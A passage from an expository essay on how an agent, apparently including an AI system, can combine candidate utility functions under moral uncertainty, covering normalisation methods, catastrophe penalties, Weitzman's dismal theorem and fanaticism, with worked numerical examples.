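Wei Dai replied that the best policy, and so the set of suitable weights, depends on the agent's beliefs about which choices it will face. A policy that looks optimal given today's beliefs may not have looked optimal given yesterday's, and Stiennon conceded in an added note that it is unclear which beliefs to use. So the theorem supports using consistent weights to trade off values, but it gives no reason to regard any particular weights as correct.

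### Letting the stakes count

Moral philosophers have a different argument for the weighted sum, based on cases in which an agent that considers only its credences chooses badly. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising *expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The agent multiplies the option's choiceworthiness according to each theory by its credence in that theory and adds up the results.

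In one of their cases, Susan has credence 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and 0.5 that it has significant value. Option A is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, and option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong on both. If a permissible option counts 0, a slight wrong −1 and an extreme wrong −100, the expected choiceworthiness of A and C is −50 each and that of B is −1 (own calculation). Susan should choose B, just as Jackson's physician should choose the drug that brings only partial relief.

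But if Susan chooses B, she is certain to do something slightly wrong. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, which would rule out B. MacAskill and colleagues think this principle is easy to confuse with a better one, that a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong *instead of* something she believes to be right. Susan can choose B without violating the better principle, because she has no belief about which of A and C is right.

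Cases like Susan's are strong evidence that the size of the stakes has to count alongside the credences. They are weaker evidence for a plain credence-weighted sum, because a rule that gave an extreme wrong more than proportionate weight would also recommend B. Excluding such rules requires something like the axioms of Harsanyi's theorem.

MacAskill and colleagues also limit their claim to theories that meet two conditions. *Interval-scale measurability* means that the gaps between options can be compared in size within each theory, so that one gap can be twice another. *Unit-comparability* means that the sizes of gaps can also be compared across theories.

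### Averaging over facts and averaging over values

Even if both conditions hold, "expected value" is ambiguous when an agent is unsure about both facts and values. Under the usual rule, which Dietrich and Jabarian call Standard Expectationalism, the agent first evaluates a gamble as a whole according to each candidate, then averages over candidates. An *ex-post* version takes the value of each final outcome according to each candidate, and averages over outcomes and candidates together.

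The standard rule and the ex-post version agree if every candidate values a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes, but they can disagree otherwise. For example, an even gamble might have outcomes worth 0 and 100 on both of two equally credible candidates. One candidate values the gamble at 50, while the other is risk-averse and values it at 40. The standard rule gives 45 and the ex-post version gives 50. An agent that could instead have a sure outcome worth 47 on both candidates would take it under the standard rule but choose the gamble under the ex-post version (own calculation).

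Armstrong's mixture avoids this ambiguity because it assumes that every candidate is a utility function over outcomes and ranks gambles by expected utility. The ambiguity remains if the agent is also unsure how risk-averse it should be.

### Candidates with vague edges

So far each candidate has been a single, exact function. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2013) instead gives each member of society a *set* of possible utility functions, so an option has an interval of utilities for each person rather than one number. An agent is in a similar position if it thinks pain may be a disaster variable but can only say roughly how steep the penalty is.

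Danan and colleagues generalise the Pareto condition and add the condition that the social ranking of two options depends only on how the members rate those two. For exact utilities, the two conditions again lead to a single weighted sum. For sets of utilities, they allow society's interval to be built from many weighted sums of the members' intervals, and each person's interval can enter twice, once with a positive weight and once with a negative one.

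Suppose that an option's utility lies between 0 and 1 for each of two people. One permissible rule adds the intervals and puts the social utility between 0 and 2. Another doubles the sum and then subtracts the original sum. With exact numbers, both rules would give the same result. With intervals, the sum that is doubled and the sum that is subtracted can take different values, so the second rule's result runs from −2 to 4. The Pareto condition therefore narrows down the rule less when the candidates are vague, and many more pairs of options may go unranked.

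### Why the scale matters

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change an agent's choices when the agent has only that function, but it can change them when the agent combines the function with another.

Suppose the ministry has credence 0.7 in a candidate utility function u that gives the nesting ground no value, and 0.3 in a candidate v that gives it a high value. Building over the ground scores 10 on u and 0 on v, while sparing it scores 0 on u and 20 on v. The mixture 0.7u + 0.3v gives 7 for building and 6 for sparing, so the ministry builds. Multiplying v by 2 doesn't change how v ranks any options or gambles, but it raises the mixture's score for sparing the ground to 12, so the ministry spares it (own calculation).

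Adding a constant to v would still change nothing, so only the units matter. The agent needs a *normalisation*, a rule that fixes the unit of each candidate before it adds them. One family of rules divides each candidate by some measure of how widely its scores are spread:

U = p₁ × u₁/s(u₁) + p₂ × u₂/s(u₂) + … + pₙ × uₙ/s(uₙ).

Here pᵢ is the credence in candidate i and s is the measure of spread. A candidate that gives every option the same score cannot affect the choice, so the agent can leave that candidate as it is.

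### Equal ranges

The simplest choice is the range,

s(u) = max u − min u,

which puts the best and worst options on every candidate one unit apart. Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories, under the name of the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Economists call the version for people *relative utilitarianism*.

According to Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms about how society's ranking responds to its members' preferences. One important axiom is that redundant options, those that every member finds exactly as good as some other option on the list, must not affect how the remaining options are ranked. Brandl extended the result to people who also disagree about facts.

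Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord illustrate an awkward consequence of range normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying.

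On the absolutist theory, every option is either permissible or forbidden, so a lie loses the entire range. On the utilitarian theory, saving a family of four gains 4 units out of a range of 20 billion. After normalisation, the lie loses 0.01 × 1, and saving the family gains only about 0.99 × 0.0000000002. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million (own calculation).

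Range normalisation is flawed because it sets each theory's scale using only its best and worst options. If a theory has rare, enormous extremes, this shrinks all its ordinary differences to almost nothing.

### Equal variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore look for a scale on which equally credible theories have what they call *equal say*, meaning equal influence on decisions. They favour dividing by the standard deviation,

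s(u) = √(mean of (u − ū)²),

where ū is the candidate's average score over the options. This gives every candidate a variance of 1.

The paper's first argument is geometrical. A candidate that scores all options equally has no influence, so a candidate's distance from the nearest such "uniform" function is a natural measure of its influence. With two options, each candidate is a point on a plane, and the uniform functions lie on the diagonal. Three of the paper's examples, (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1), lie about 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12 from the diagonal, in proportion to their standard deviations of 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 (own calculation). For any finite number of options, equalizing the distances is the same as equalizing the variances.

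The argument depends on measuring distance in the ordinary straight-line way. The same reasoning leads back to the range if we use the largest difference on any single option, and to the average distance from the median if we add up the differences. Straight-line distance has the advantage of treating all directions alike, but the authors admit that it is not obviously right for this purpose.

Their second argument is based on the idea of voting power. Adding a tiny amount of credence to one theory, without knowing how the rest is distributed, could reverse the ranking of two options. The chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between the options on that theory, and the benefit of a reversal, by the theory's own standard, is the same gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and averaging squared gaps over all pairs of options gives the variance. Counting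 only the chance of a reversal would give the average gap instead.

Since variance follows from the most natural version of both arguments, the authors tentatively conclude that it is the best of these methods. Their conclusion depends on accepting equal say, and it does not guarantee a sensible answer for Sophie, because whether she may save her family depends on how much is at stake in unrelated decisions. Suppose half her options are forbidden on the absolutist theory, so that its standard deviation is 0.5 and lying loses 2 units. If the standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is 100 lives, saving four people gains 0.04 units. Weighted by credence, the gain is about 0.04 and the loss about 0.02, so she should lie. If the standard deviation is 1,000 lives, the gain falls to 0.004 and she should tell the truth (own calculation).

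Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each mentioned another scale, mainly to show that the range was an arbitrary choice. Sen's is equivalent to using the gap between the mean and the worst option, and Sepielli's uses the gap between the best option and the mean. Both scales give different weights to theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose one theory assigns 0 to nine options and −10 to a tenth, and another assigns 0 to the same nine and +10 to the tenth. The gap between the best option and the mean is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so Sepielli's scale gives the first theory nine times the weight of the second (own calculation).

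Armstrong nevertheless finds this scale the most appealing. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, he points out that an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function could only act at random, so the gap between the mean and the best option is how much utility it would give up to learn that function.

### Which options count

Each of these scales depends on a list of options. A *narrow* method uses the options in the decision at hand, and a *broad* method uses every option the agent might ever face. Lockhart's proposal is narrow, which makes it easy to apply, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that narrow methods can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

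Their example has three theories, with credences 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Option | Theory R (0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any narrow method has to treat the gap between them as equally large on every theory, so the agent chooses whichever option has more credence behind it. This can produce a cycle, as when B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. If the agent instead keeps one scale for all three options, A scores 0.9, B scores 1.0 and C scores 1.1, so there is no cycle (own calculation).

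A second advantage of broad methods is that the stakes of a decision can differ between theories. Whether to lie can be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, whereas a narrow method gives every decision the same stakes on both theories. Broad methods are harder to apply, however, because an agent rarely knows how an option compares with all the others it could ever face. The authors accept this because they want a criterion for correct decisions, not a procedure for making them.

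A broad method that uses the mean or variance also needs a weight for each possible option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by the probability the agent assigned to facing it before learning anything. Tarsney (2019) discusses a voting rule for moral theories that also needs such weights, and doubts that any natural choice of them would prevent irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result.

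Armstrong had collaborated with the same three authors, but his conclusions differ from theirs. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he worries about distinctions that don't affect any candidate's scores, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal. Suppose that plan A scores 1 on candidate u and 0 on v, plan B scores 0 on u and 1 on v, and plan C scores 0 on both. An agent with credence 0.51 in u and 0.49 in v chooses A under variance normalisation. If A is listed twice, once in blue ink and once in black, and all four entries count equally, the standard deviation of u rises to 0.5 and that of v falls to 0.433. A then scores 1.02 and B scores 1.13 (own calculation), so the agent chooses B instead. The range of each candidate doesn't change, because the duplicate doesn't alter the best or worst score.

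Irrelevant observations cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent will see whether the day is wet or dry before it acts, with equal probability. Candidate u depends only on what the agent does on wet days, candidate v depends only on what it does on dry days, and the two have equal variance. If the dry days are then split into two equally likely kinds, according to whether a distant star looks slightly red, a policy specifies a separate choice for each kind. Good and bad choices partly cancel out across the two kinds, so the standard deviation of v over all policies falls by a factor of √2, and v's weight rises by 41 per cent (own calculation).

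Armstrong tests five scales against four axioms. *Reflection* requires u and −u to have the same unit. *Cloning* requires duplicate options to make no difference. *Weak irrelevance* allows the agent to ignore the difference between two observations if no candidate utility function depends on it. *Strong irrelevance* allows this even when the agent might make some third observation instead, as in the case of the star.

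| Candidate divided by | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Best minus mean | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mean minus worst | no | no | yes | yes |
| Average gap between options | yes | no | no | no |
| Standard deviation | yes | no | yes | no |

Only the range, which Armstrong considers the crudest of the five, satisfies all the axioms. He adds that an agent with a principled way of weighting options has less reason to insist on the cloning axiom, since it could divide an option's weight between its duplicates. This helps variance in the ink case but not in the star case. But Sophie's case seems a worse failure than either. The axioms and the principle of equal say favor different methods, and no method in the table satisfies both.

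A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested avoiding remote possibilities by making an extra dollar equally valuable under every candidate utility function. Candidates that attach almost no value to money would then get enormous weights, though using a broad basket of resources instead might reduce the problem. The same commenter later found a worse problem, which arises if the value of spending on a candidate's aims grows with the logarithm of the amount. As the agent spends less on those aims, an extra dollar spent on them becomes more valuable, so the rule gives the candidate less weight and the agent spends even less, until it spends nothing.

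### The number of variables as a hidden scale

For uncertainty about which variables matter, the choice of scale has a direct and rather large effect. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that only variable a matters. It has credence 0.5 that ten variables matter equally, namely a and nine others, b₁ to b₉. The variables are independent across the options, with the same range and the same variance. The two candidates are

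u = a and v = a + b₁ + … + b₉.

If the agent averages the utility functions, the weight on a is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the weight on each other variable is 0.5. This is the method of inclusion probabilities.

With variance normalisation, the agent divides v by √10, because the variances of independent variables add. The weight on a is then 0.5 + 0.158 = 0.658, and the weight on each other variable is 0.158, which is 0.24 times the weight on a.

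Range normalisation divides v by 10 if one option has all ten variables at their best and another has all ten at their worst. The weights are 0.55 and 0.05, and the ratio is 0.09 (all own calculations).

| Scale | Weight of b₁ relative to a | Units of b₁ worth one unit of a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2 |
| Equal variance | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Equal range | 0.09 | 11 |

With N variables in the longer list, the relative weights are 1/2, 1/(1 + √N) and 1/(1 + N). So under either normalisation, an agent that thinks of more things that might matter gives less weight to each of them. The credences are the same in all three rows. If b₁ stands for birds and a for human health, the ministry would give up one unit of health to save three units of birdlife in the first row but not in the other two.

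The middle figure also depends on how the variables are correlated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 across the options, the standard deviation of v would be 7.4 instead of 3.2, and the ratio would fall to 0.12 (own calculation). How much the ministry values birds would then depend partly on whether the sites that are good for birds also tend to be quiet.

The three scales reflect different ideas about value. Without normalisation, a unit of health is worth the same whether or not birds also matter, so discovering that birds matter adds to the total at stake. Normalisation fixes the total, so each new source of value reduces the share of the others. The first idea is more plausible for candidates like these, because someone who becomes convinced that birds matter usually concludes that human health must now be weighed against them, not that it matters less than she had thought.

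Armstrong's 2021 mixture follows the first idea. Each linear variable has a coefficient of 1 in every candidate that includes it, so the candidates share a common unit and need no normalisation. In his basic case, every candidate has the same number of linear variables. When that number is uncertain, the utilities of candidates with more variables can vary more, so those candidates have more influence on the average.

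The common unit is an assumption that needs to be justified for every variable. An error in the unit only changes the weight of a linear variable, but it changes how steeply the penalty rises for a disaster variable. A level of −3 carries a penalty of e³, about 20. The same level becomes −6 in units half as large, and the penalty becomes e⁶, about 403 (own calculation).

Sometimes a judgement that the candidates share can set the common unit. Both candidates above include a, so it's natural to assume that they agree on its value. But this approach can give one candidate far too much influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a theory that agrees with utilitarianism about the value of saving lives but holds that a lie is worse than the loss of 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories share a unit, a credence of one in a million in the second is enough for the weighted sum to forbid a lie that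 would save billions of lives. A candidate with steep penalties can dominate any mixture in the same way.

### Whether the candidates can be compared at all

Some philosophers think the search for a common scale is misguided. James Hudson (1989) and Edward Gracely (1996) argued that comparisons between moral theories are never possible, and John Broome holds that they almost never are. On Broome's view, each theory has its own units of value, and nothing outside the theories determines how many units of one equal a unit of another. If he is right, the weights in the sum have no correct values, and sceptics take this as a strong reason to reject expected choiceworthiness. One response is to use a rule that needs no common scale, such as following the theory with the most credence.

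Hudson gave pleasure and self-realisation as an obvious example of values that nobody could compare. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Rebecca, who has equal credence in the theory that pleasure makes a life good and the theory that self-realisation does. She can have a life with vast pleasure and almost no self-realisation, the reverse, or a life with the full amount of both except for one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. It seems clear that she should choose the last.

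Rebecca needs only a very rough comparison of the two theories to choose the middle life. If that life has 99.9 per cent of the best available amount of each good, it has the highest expected value as long as full self-realisation is worth between roughly a thousandth as much as full pleasure and a thousand times as much (own calculation). Her case therefore counts against the claim that the two theories are wholly incomparable, but it is compatible with there being no exact rate of exchange. In less extreme cases, which life has the highest expected value depends on the exact rate.

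A different reply concedes the point and treats normalisation as a convention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims that someone who equalises variances might be making: (1) the theories do compare in this way, (2) an agent should treat them as if they did, to prevent extreme theories from dominating the decision, or (3) the theories do not compare at all, but a decision still requires some scale. The authors disagree among themselves about the first claim, but think the principle of equal say is clearly relevant to the other two. They also report an objection to giving theories equal say: one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if little is at stake according to a theory, the agent should represent it that way.

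The objection is good when we have independent evidence about the stakes, as we do when two candidates share most of their variables. It has less force for theories with nothing in common, because then there are no independent stakes for the normalisation to distort.

An agent may also think that a correct scale exists but not know what it is. Averaging over the possible scales does not solve the problem. Suppose a unit of v is equally likely to be worth 3 units of u or a third of a unit. Then a unit of v is worth 1.67 units of u on average, but a unit of u is also worth 1.67 units of v on average (own calculation). Whichever candidate the agent uses as the unit of measurement, the other appears to deserve more weight.

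## Penalties for catastrophic outcomes

A candidate utility function can represent a catastrophe by a penalty on some variable, such as suffering or the loss of a safety margin. When an agent averages the candidates, its doubt about whether the variable matters can reduce the catastrophe to a modest loss or make almost no difference, depending on the shape of the penalty.

### Four shapes

Let v be an airport's safety margin, with a critical level at 0, and suppose the rest of the airport is worth 100 points. A *step* removes all 100 points once the margin is gone. A *clamped slope* removes them gradually, for example 10 points for each unit below 0, until none are left at −10. An *exponential* penalty subtracts e^(−v), which grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time v falls by one unit. An *infinite* penalty makes every outcome below the critical level infinitely worse than every outcome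 above it.

The last column of the table gives the expected loss for an agent with a credence of only 0.01 that the margin matters in this way (own calculation).

| Penalty | Loss at −1 | Loss at −5 | Loss at −10 | Expected loss at −10, credence 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Clamped slope | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 | 220 |
| Infinite | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

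The step and the slope can never cost more than the value they destroy, so a low credence makes them cheap. An exponential penalty has no such limit. Averaging multiplies it by the credence p, and

p × e^(−v) = e^(−(v + ln(1/p))),

so a credence of 0.01 has the same effect as raising v by 4.6 units. Even a credence of one in a million raises it by only 13.8 units (own calculation). A sceptical agent can go a little further below the critical level than a convinced one, but then it meets the same penalty.

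An infinite penalty stays infinite when multiplied by any nonzero credence. If every option has some chance of crossing the critical level, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent cannot rank them. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that many agents have some credence in a moral theory on which a given option is infinitely good and some in a theory on which it is infinitely bad. The option's expected value is then undefined. The agent could instead rank options by the probability of infinite gain minus the probability of infinite loss. But it would then have to prefer a near-certainty of enormous suffering to a guaranteed astronomical good if the first option also had a slightly better chance of infinite gain than of infinite loss.

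### A threshold in an unknown place

Suppose the agent is sure that safety is a necessary variable but does not know the critical level t. Each possible t gives a candidate with a step in a different place. At a given v, the candidates with t below v keep the linear value and the others lose it. The mixture therefore has a slope instead of a step, because it multiplies the linear value by the probability that t is below v, and so that the agent has not crossed the threshold.

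For example, if t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, a margin of 7 keeps 70 per cent of the linear value. The resulting function is a clamped slope, which Armstrong mentioned as a gentler alternative to the step. An agent that accounts for its uncertainty about the threshold arrives at the same function without assuming that the loss is gradual.

The doubt also gives the agent a reason to keep some distance from the edge. Suppose the linear value is 100 at a margin of 10, and each unit of margin the agent gives up buys another 20 points. If it knew that t was 5, it would stop just above 5 and collect almost 200 points. If it does not know t, it maximises

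(v/10) × (100 + 20 × (10 − v)),

which is highest at v = 7.5. There it has 150 points with probability 0.75, or 112.5 in expectation. If each unit bought only 10 points or fewer, the agent would give up none of its margin (own calculation).

A step at an unknown threshold t and a gradual decline in value have the same formula, but the agent has a reason to investigate only the step, because a gradual decline has no threshold to find. If the agent could discover t before choosing, it would score 200 points on average, so the discovery is worth up to 87.5 points (own calculation).

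With an exponential penalty, uncertainty about the threshold only changes the constant that multiplies the penalty. If the penalty is e^(t − v) and the threshold t is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average penalty is 27.8 × e^(−v). A threshold known to be 3.3 would give about the same penalty (own calculation), so the agent behaves almost as if the threshold were 4, the more demanding value.

### One variable in two roles

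An agent can treat happiness as linear in its ordinary range and disastrous when very low by entering v as a linear variable and v − ω as a disaster variable, where v is happiness and ω is the critical value. If both roles are certain, the variable contributes

v − e^(−(v − ω)).

If ω is −10, the penalty at v = 0 is about 0.00005, so the variable is effectively linear there. At −10 the penalty is 1, and a further unit of happiness is worth twice as much as in the normal range. At −15 it is worth about 149 times as much (own calculation). The shift from linear value to heavy penalty is fairly quick, but there is no sudden jump.

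Two penalties can keep a variable within a range. If a hospital ward should stay between 18 and 26 degrees, the penalty at temperature v is e^(−(v − 18)) + e^(−(26 − v)). This is about 0.04 at 22 degrees, 1 at either limit and 148 at five degrees outside the range. If the agent had ten times as much credence in the lower limit as in the upper one, it would aim for about 23.2 degrees, farther from the lower limit (own calculation). Two step penalties would also keep the ward within the range, but they would give no preference for the middle.

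The same pair of exponentials holds a disaster variable of unknown sign near zero. If low and high values are equally likely to be the disastrous ones, the average penalty is

(e^v + e^(−v)) ÷ 2.

This is 1 at zero, 1.5 one unit away on either side, and 74 five units away (own calculation).

Even strong evidence about the sign lets the agent move v only slightly away from zero. With a credence of 0.99 that low values are the disastrous ones, the penalty is smallest at v = 2.3, and the agent will go no further unless it has some other reason to (own calculation). The zero point also matters, because if the designers set it somewhere other than the present state of the world, a penalty meant to restrain the agent will instead reward it for moving the world there.

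### How a change of units reverses a choice

In the numerical example of the mixture, outcome A had four linear variables at 10 and two disaster variables at 0, and it scored 19. Consider now outcome C, in which the linear variables stand at 20 each, no necessary variable is lost, and one of the disaster variables falls to −5. Half of the variables of each kind matter, so the score is

C: 1/2 × 80 − 1/2 × (e⁵ + 1) ≈ −34.7.

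The agent prefers A. But suppose somebody had recorded the falling variable in units twice as large. The same state of the world would then stand at −2.5, and the score would be

C: 1/2 × 80 − 1/2 × (e^2.5 + 1) ≈ 33.4,

so the agent would prefer C (own calculation). Nothing about the two outcomes has changed.

A larger weight could correct for this if the variable were linear, but here it would make the two penalties equal at only one level. Choosing the unit of a disaster variable is therefore a value judgment, because one unit is the amount of worsening that makes the catastrophe 2.7 times as bad. The penalty is not specified until designers decide how much worsening that is.

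### Unknown steepness

Doubt about the unit is the same thing as doubt about how steeply the penalty rises. Write the penalty as e^(−kv), where k is its steepness. Suppose the agent has credence 0.99 that k is 1 and credence 0.01 that it is 3. At v = −5 the expected penalty is

0.99 × e⁵ + 0.01 × e¹⁵ ≈ 147 + 32,690.

The unlikely value of k accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total, and outcome C now scores about −16,400. The unlikely value starts to account for more than half of the penalty at v = −2.3, or at v = −6.9 if its credence were one in a million (own calculation).

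These numbers need not change the agent's behaviour much, although they look alarming. If k is certainly 1, the agent prefers C to A as long as the disaster variable stays above −3.7. With the uncertain k, the limit is −2.6. An agent that controls the variable will therefore stop about one unit earlier.

The effect is far larger when the agent can only change the probability of a disaster. Suppose it can reduce by one in a thousand the chance that one disaster variable falls from 0 to −5. If k is certainly 1, this reduction is worth 0.07 points. With the uncertain k, it is worth 16.4 points, which is most of the total value of outcome A (own calculation). The agent would therefore give up to 16.4 points to reduce a small risk, mainly because of a steepness it considers very unlikely.

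If k can take any positive value, the average may not exist. Suppose k has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that large values quickly become improbable. The expected penalty is 2 at half a unit below zero, 10 at 0.9 units below, and infinite at one unit or more below (own calculation). It is infinite there, even though each value of k gives a finite penalty, because the penalty grows with k at least as fast as the probability shrinks.

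### Expectations that do not converge

The standard example of an infinite expectation built from finite amounts is the *St Petersburg gamble*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2 points if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds one point to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that this is a problem for choice because standard theory gives the same infinite value to the gamble, to a one-half chance of playing it, and to a version with doubled prizes, although these are plainly not equally good.

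The paper's alternative uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones of different sizes. A chance p of playing is then worth p times as much as playing for certain. This restores the comparisons but violates the *continuity axiom* of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

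The economist Martin Weitzman argued that infinite expectations can also arise from ordinary scientific uncertainty. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers how much present consumption a society should give up for one sure unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Present consumption is 1, future consumption is C, and Y is the logarithm of C. An extra unit has a value of C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk, so the amount to give up is proportional to the expected value of

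C^(−η) = e^(−ηY).

This is the exponential penalty again, with Y as the disaster variable and η as the steepness. If Y is normally distributed with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, the expected penalty is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

But the society does not know s. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution of credence over the possible values of s, and updates it on a finite number of observations. Weitzman uses a prior in which credence falls as a power of s. Averaging over the remaining possibilities for s turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of an extreme fall in Y declines only as a power of its size. The penalty grows exponentially with the size of the fall, which is faster than any power, so its expected value is infinite. More observations make the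 power higher, but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite.

As with uncertain k, the problem arises because an unknown quantity multiplies the exponent. In the earlier case that quantity was the steepness, and the agent knew how far the variable had fallen. Weitzman's society knows the steepness but not how widely Y can spread.

Weitzman removes the infinity by putting a floor under consumption. He derives the floor from how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. This is analogous to the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. With η = 2, the floor is about 1 per cent of present consumption if the value is 100 times consumption per head, and 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times. His *dismal theorem* is that as the value of survival rises without limit, the amount of present consumption that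 one sure unit of future consumption is worth also rises without limit, however much data the society has.

Where the floor is set matters a great deal. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the value of an extra unit at the floor a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. If the probability density in the tail falls as the sixth power of the distance, the density is only about 11 times lower at the new floor, so the worst cases contribute roughly nine times as much to the expectation (own calculation).

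Besides the fat tail, the theorem assumes that relative risk aversion stays above some positive level as consumption falls, and that nothing known beforehand puts a firm limit on the damage. Weitzman thinks most risks fail the last condition because they affect only a small part of what people own, but that climate change could threaten everything at once.

### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus accepts Weitzman's mathematics but doubts that the conditions often hold. He objects first to the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose the world could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy it. A society with Weitzman's utility function would pay whether the probability of impact was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, whereas real societies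 accept tiny risks of destruction when prevention is ruinously expensive.

He also shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. If the probability density of very low consumption c falls as c^a when c approaches zero, the expected value is finite as long as η is less than a + 1. It is infinite only if the tail is very fat or aversion to risk is very strong.

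Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail is from falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 for ten-year periods with large falls, and 2.4, plus or minus 0.75, for falls of more than 70 per cent. Taking 3 as a representative exponent, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than people normally show.

The margin is narrower than he suggests. His exponents describe the cumulative probability of a fall, and the exponent of the density is one lower. A figure of 3 then implies a threshold of 3 for η, and the estimate for the worst falls implies 2.4 (own calculation). That is only 0.4 above 2, which Weitzman considers a plausible value for η. The data also contain no worldwide collapse, in which there would be no unharmed countries to provide aid or trade, as there can be when a single country is ruined.

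Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem does not compare policies, and an expected loss can be infinite without affecting any decision. For example, if no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they would not affect the choice between policies, however terrible they were. An agent using a mixture should therefore check whether its options differ in the tail before it worries about the tail's size.

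Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that truncating a distribution or bounding a utility function easily removes the infinity. But the result is a large finite number that depends on exactly where and how the truncation or bound is set, and nobody has good evidence for how to set it. He also pointed out that standard climate models assume a quadratic damage function, which economists fitted to small temperature changes and extended to large ones out of habit. Other functions fit the small changes equally well and lead to much stricter recommended limits on emissions.

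Later evidence is mixed. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) examined estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of three widely used models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future, and a collection of previously published estimates gave it qualified support. Whether the expectation converges seems to depend on the model, so one cannot assume it is infinite. Weitzman's claim about sensitivity still holds, because even a finite expectation can depend mostly on the part of the function that nobody has tested.

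### Fanaticism about moral theories

Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a very improbable hypothesis with very high stakes dominates a decision. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises an agent an astronomical amount of value in return for its wallet. If the agent assigns any positive probability to the stranger keeping his promise, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the option with the highest expected value.

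A moral theory can have the same effect as the mugger. In one of Baker's examples, an agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory, under which the first option is worth 10 and the second 5. It has credence 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, under which they are worth 5 and 1,000,000. The expected choiceworthiness is about 10 for the first option and 15 for the second, so the agent must follow a theory it considers almost certainly false.

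Defenders of expected choiceworthiness usually give two answers. The first is that decision theorists face the same problem with uncertainty about facts, so moral philosophers can borrow whatever solution turns out to be best. The second is to normalise the theories. Baker argues that the first answer is open to serious doubt and that the second fails.

### Bounded utility

One borrowed solution is to limit how good or bad anything can be. The agent cannot do this by assuming that every moral theory has a limited scale, because some don't. Total welfarism, for example, measures an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare, so each additional happy life adds as much as the last. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who remarks that one can always add more orphans to the calculation, and that their welfare matters just as much as that of the orphans already in it. If the agent has any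 credence in such a theory, the sum it takes across theories still includes an unlimited scale.

Instead, the agent can cap its own response to choiceworthiness. Baker tries the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which is almost equal to x when x is small and never exceeds 100. The option that the moderate theory ranks highest now scores 9.97 and the one that the fanatical theory ranks highest scores about 5, so the agent avoids the fanatical choice.

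The drawback of the bounded function appears when both theories have high stakes. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with credence 0.49, and its rival is worth 10,000 on a theory with credence 0.51. The function turns both amounts into 100, so the agent follows the slightly more probable theory and ignores a tenfold difference in stakes.

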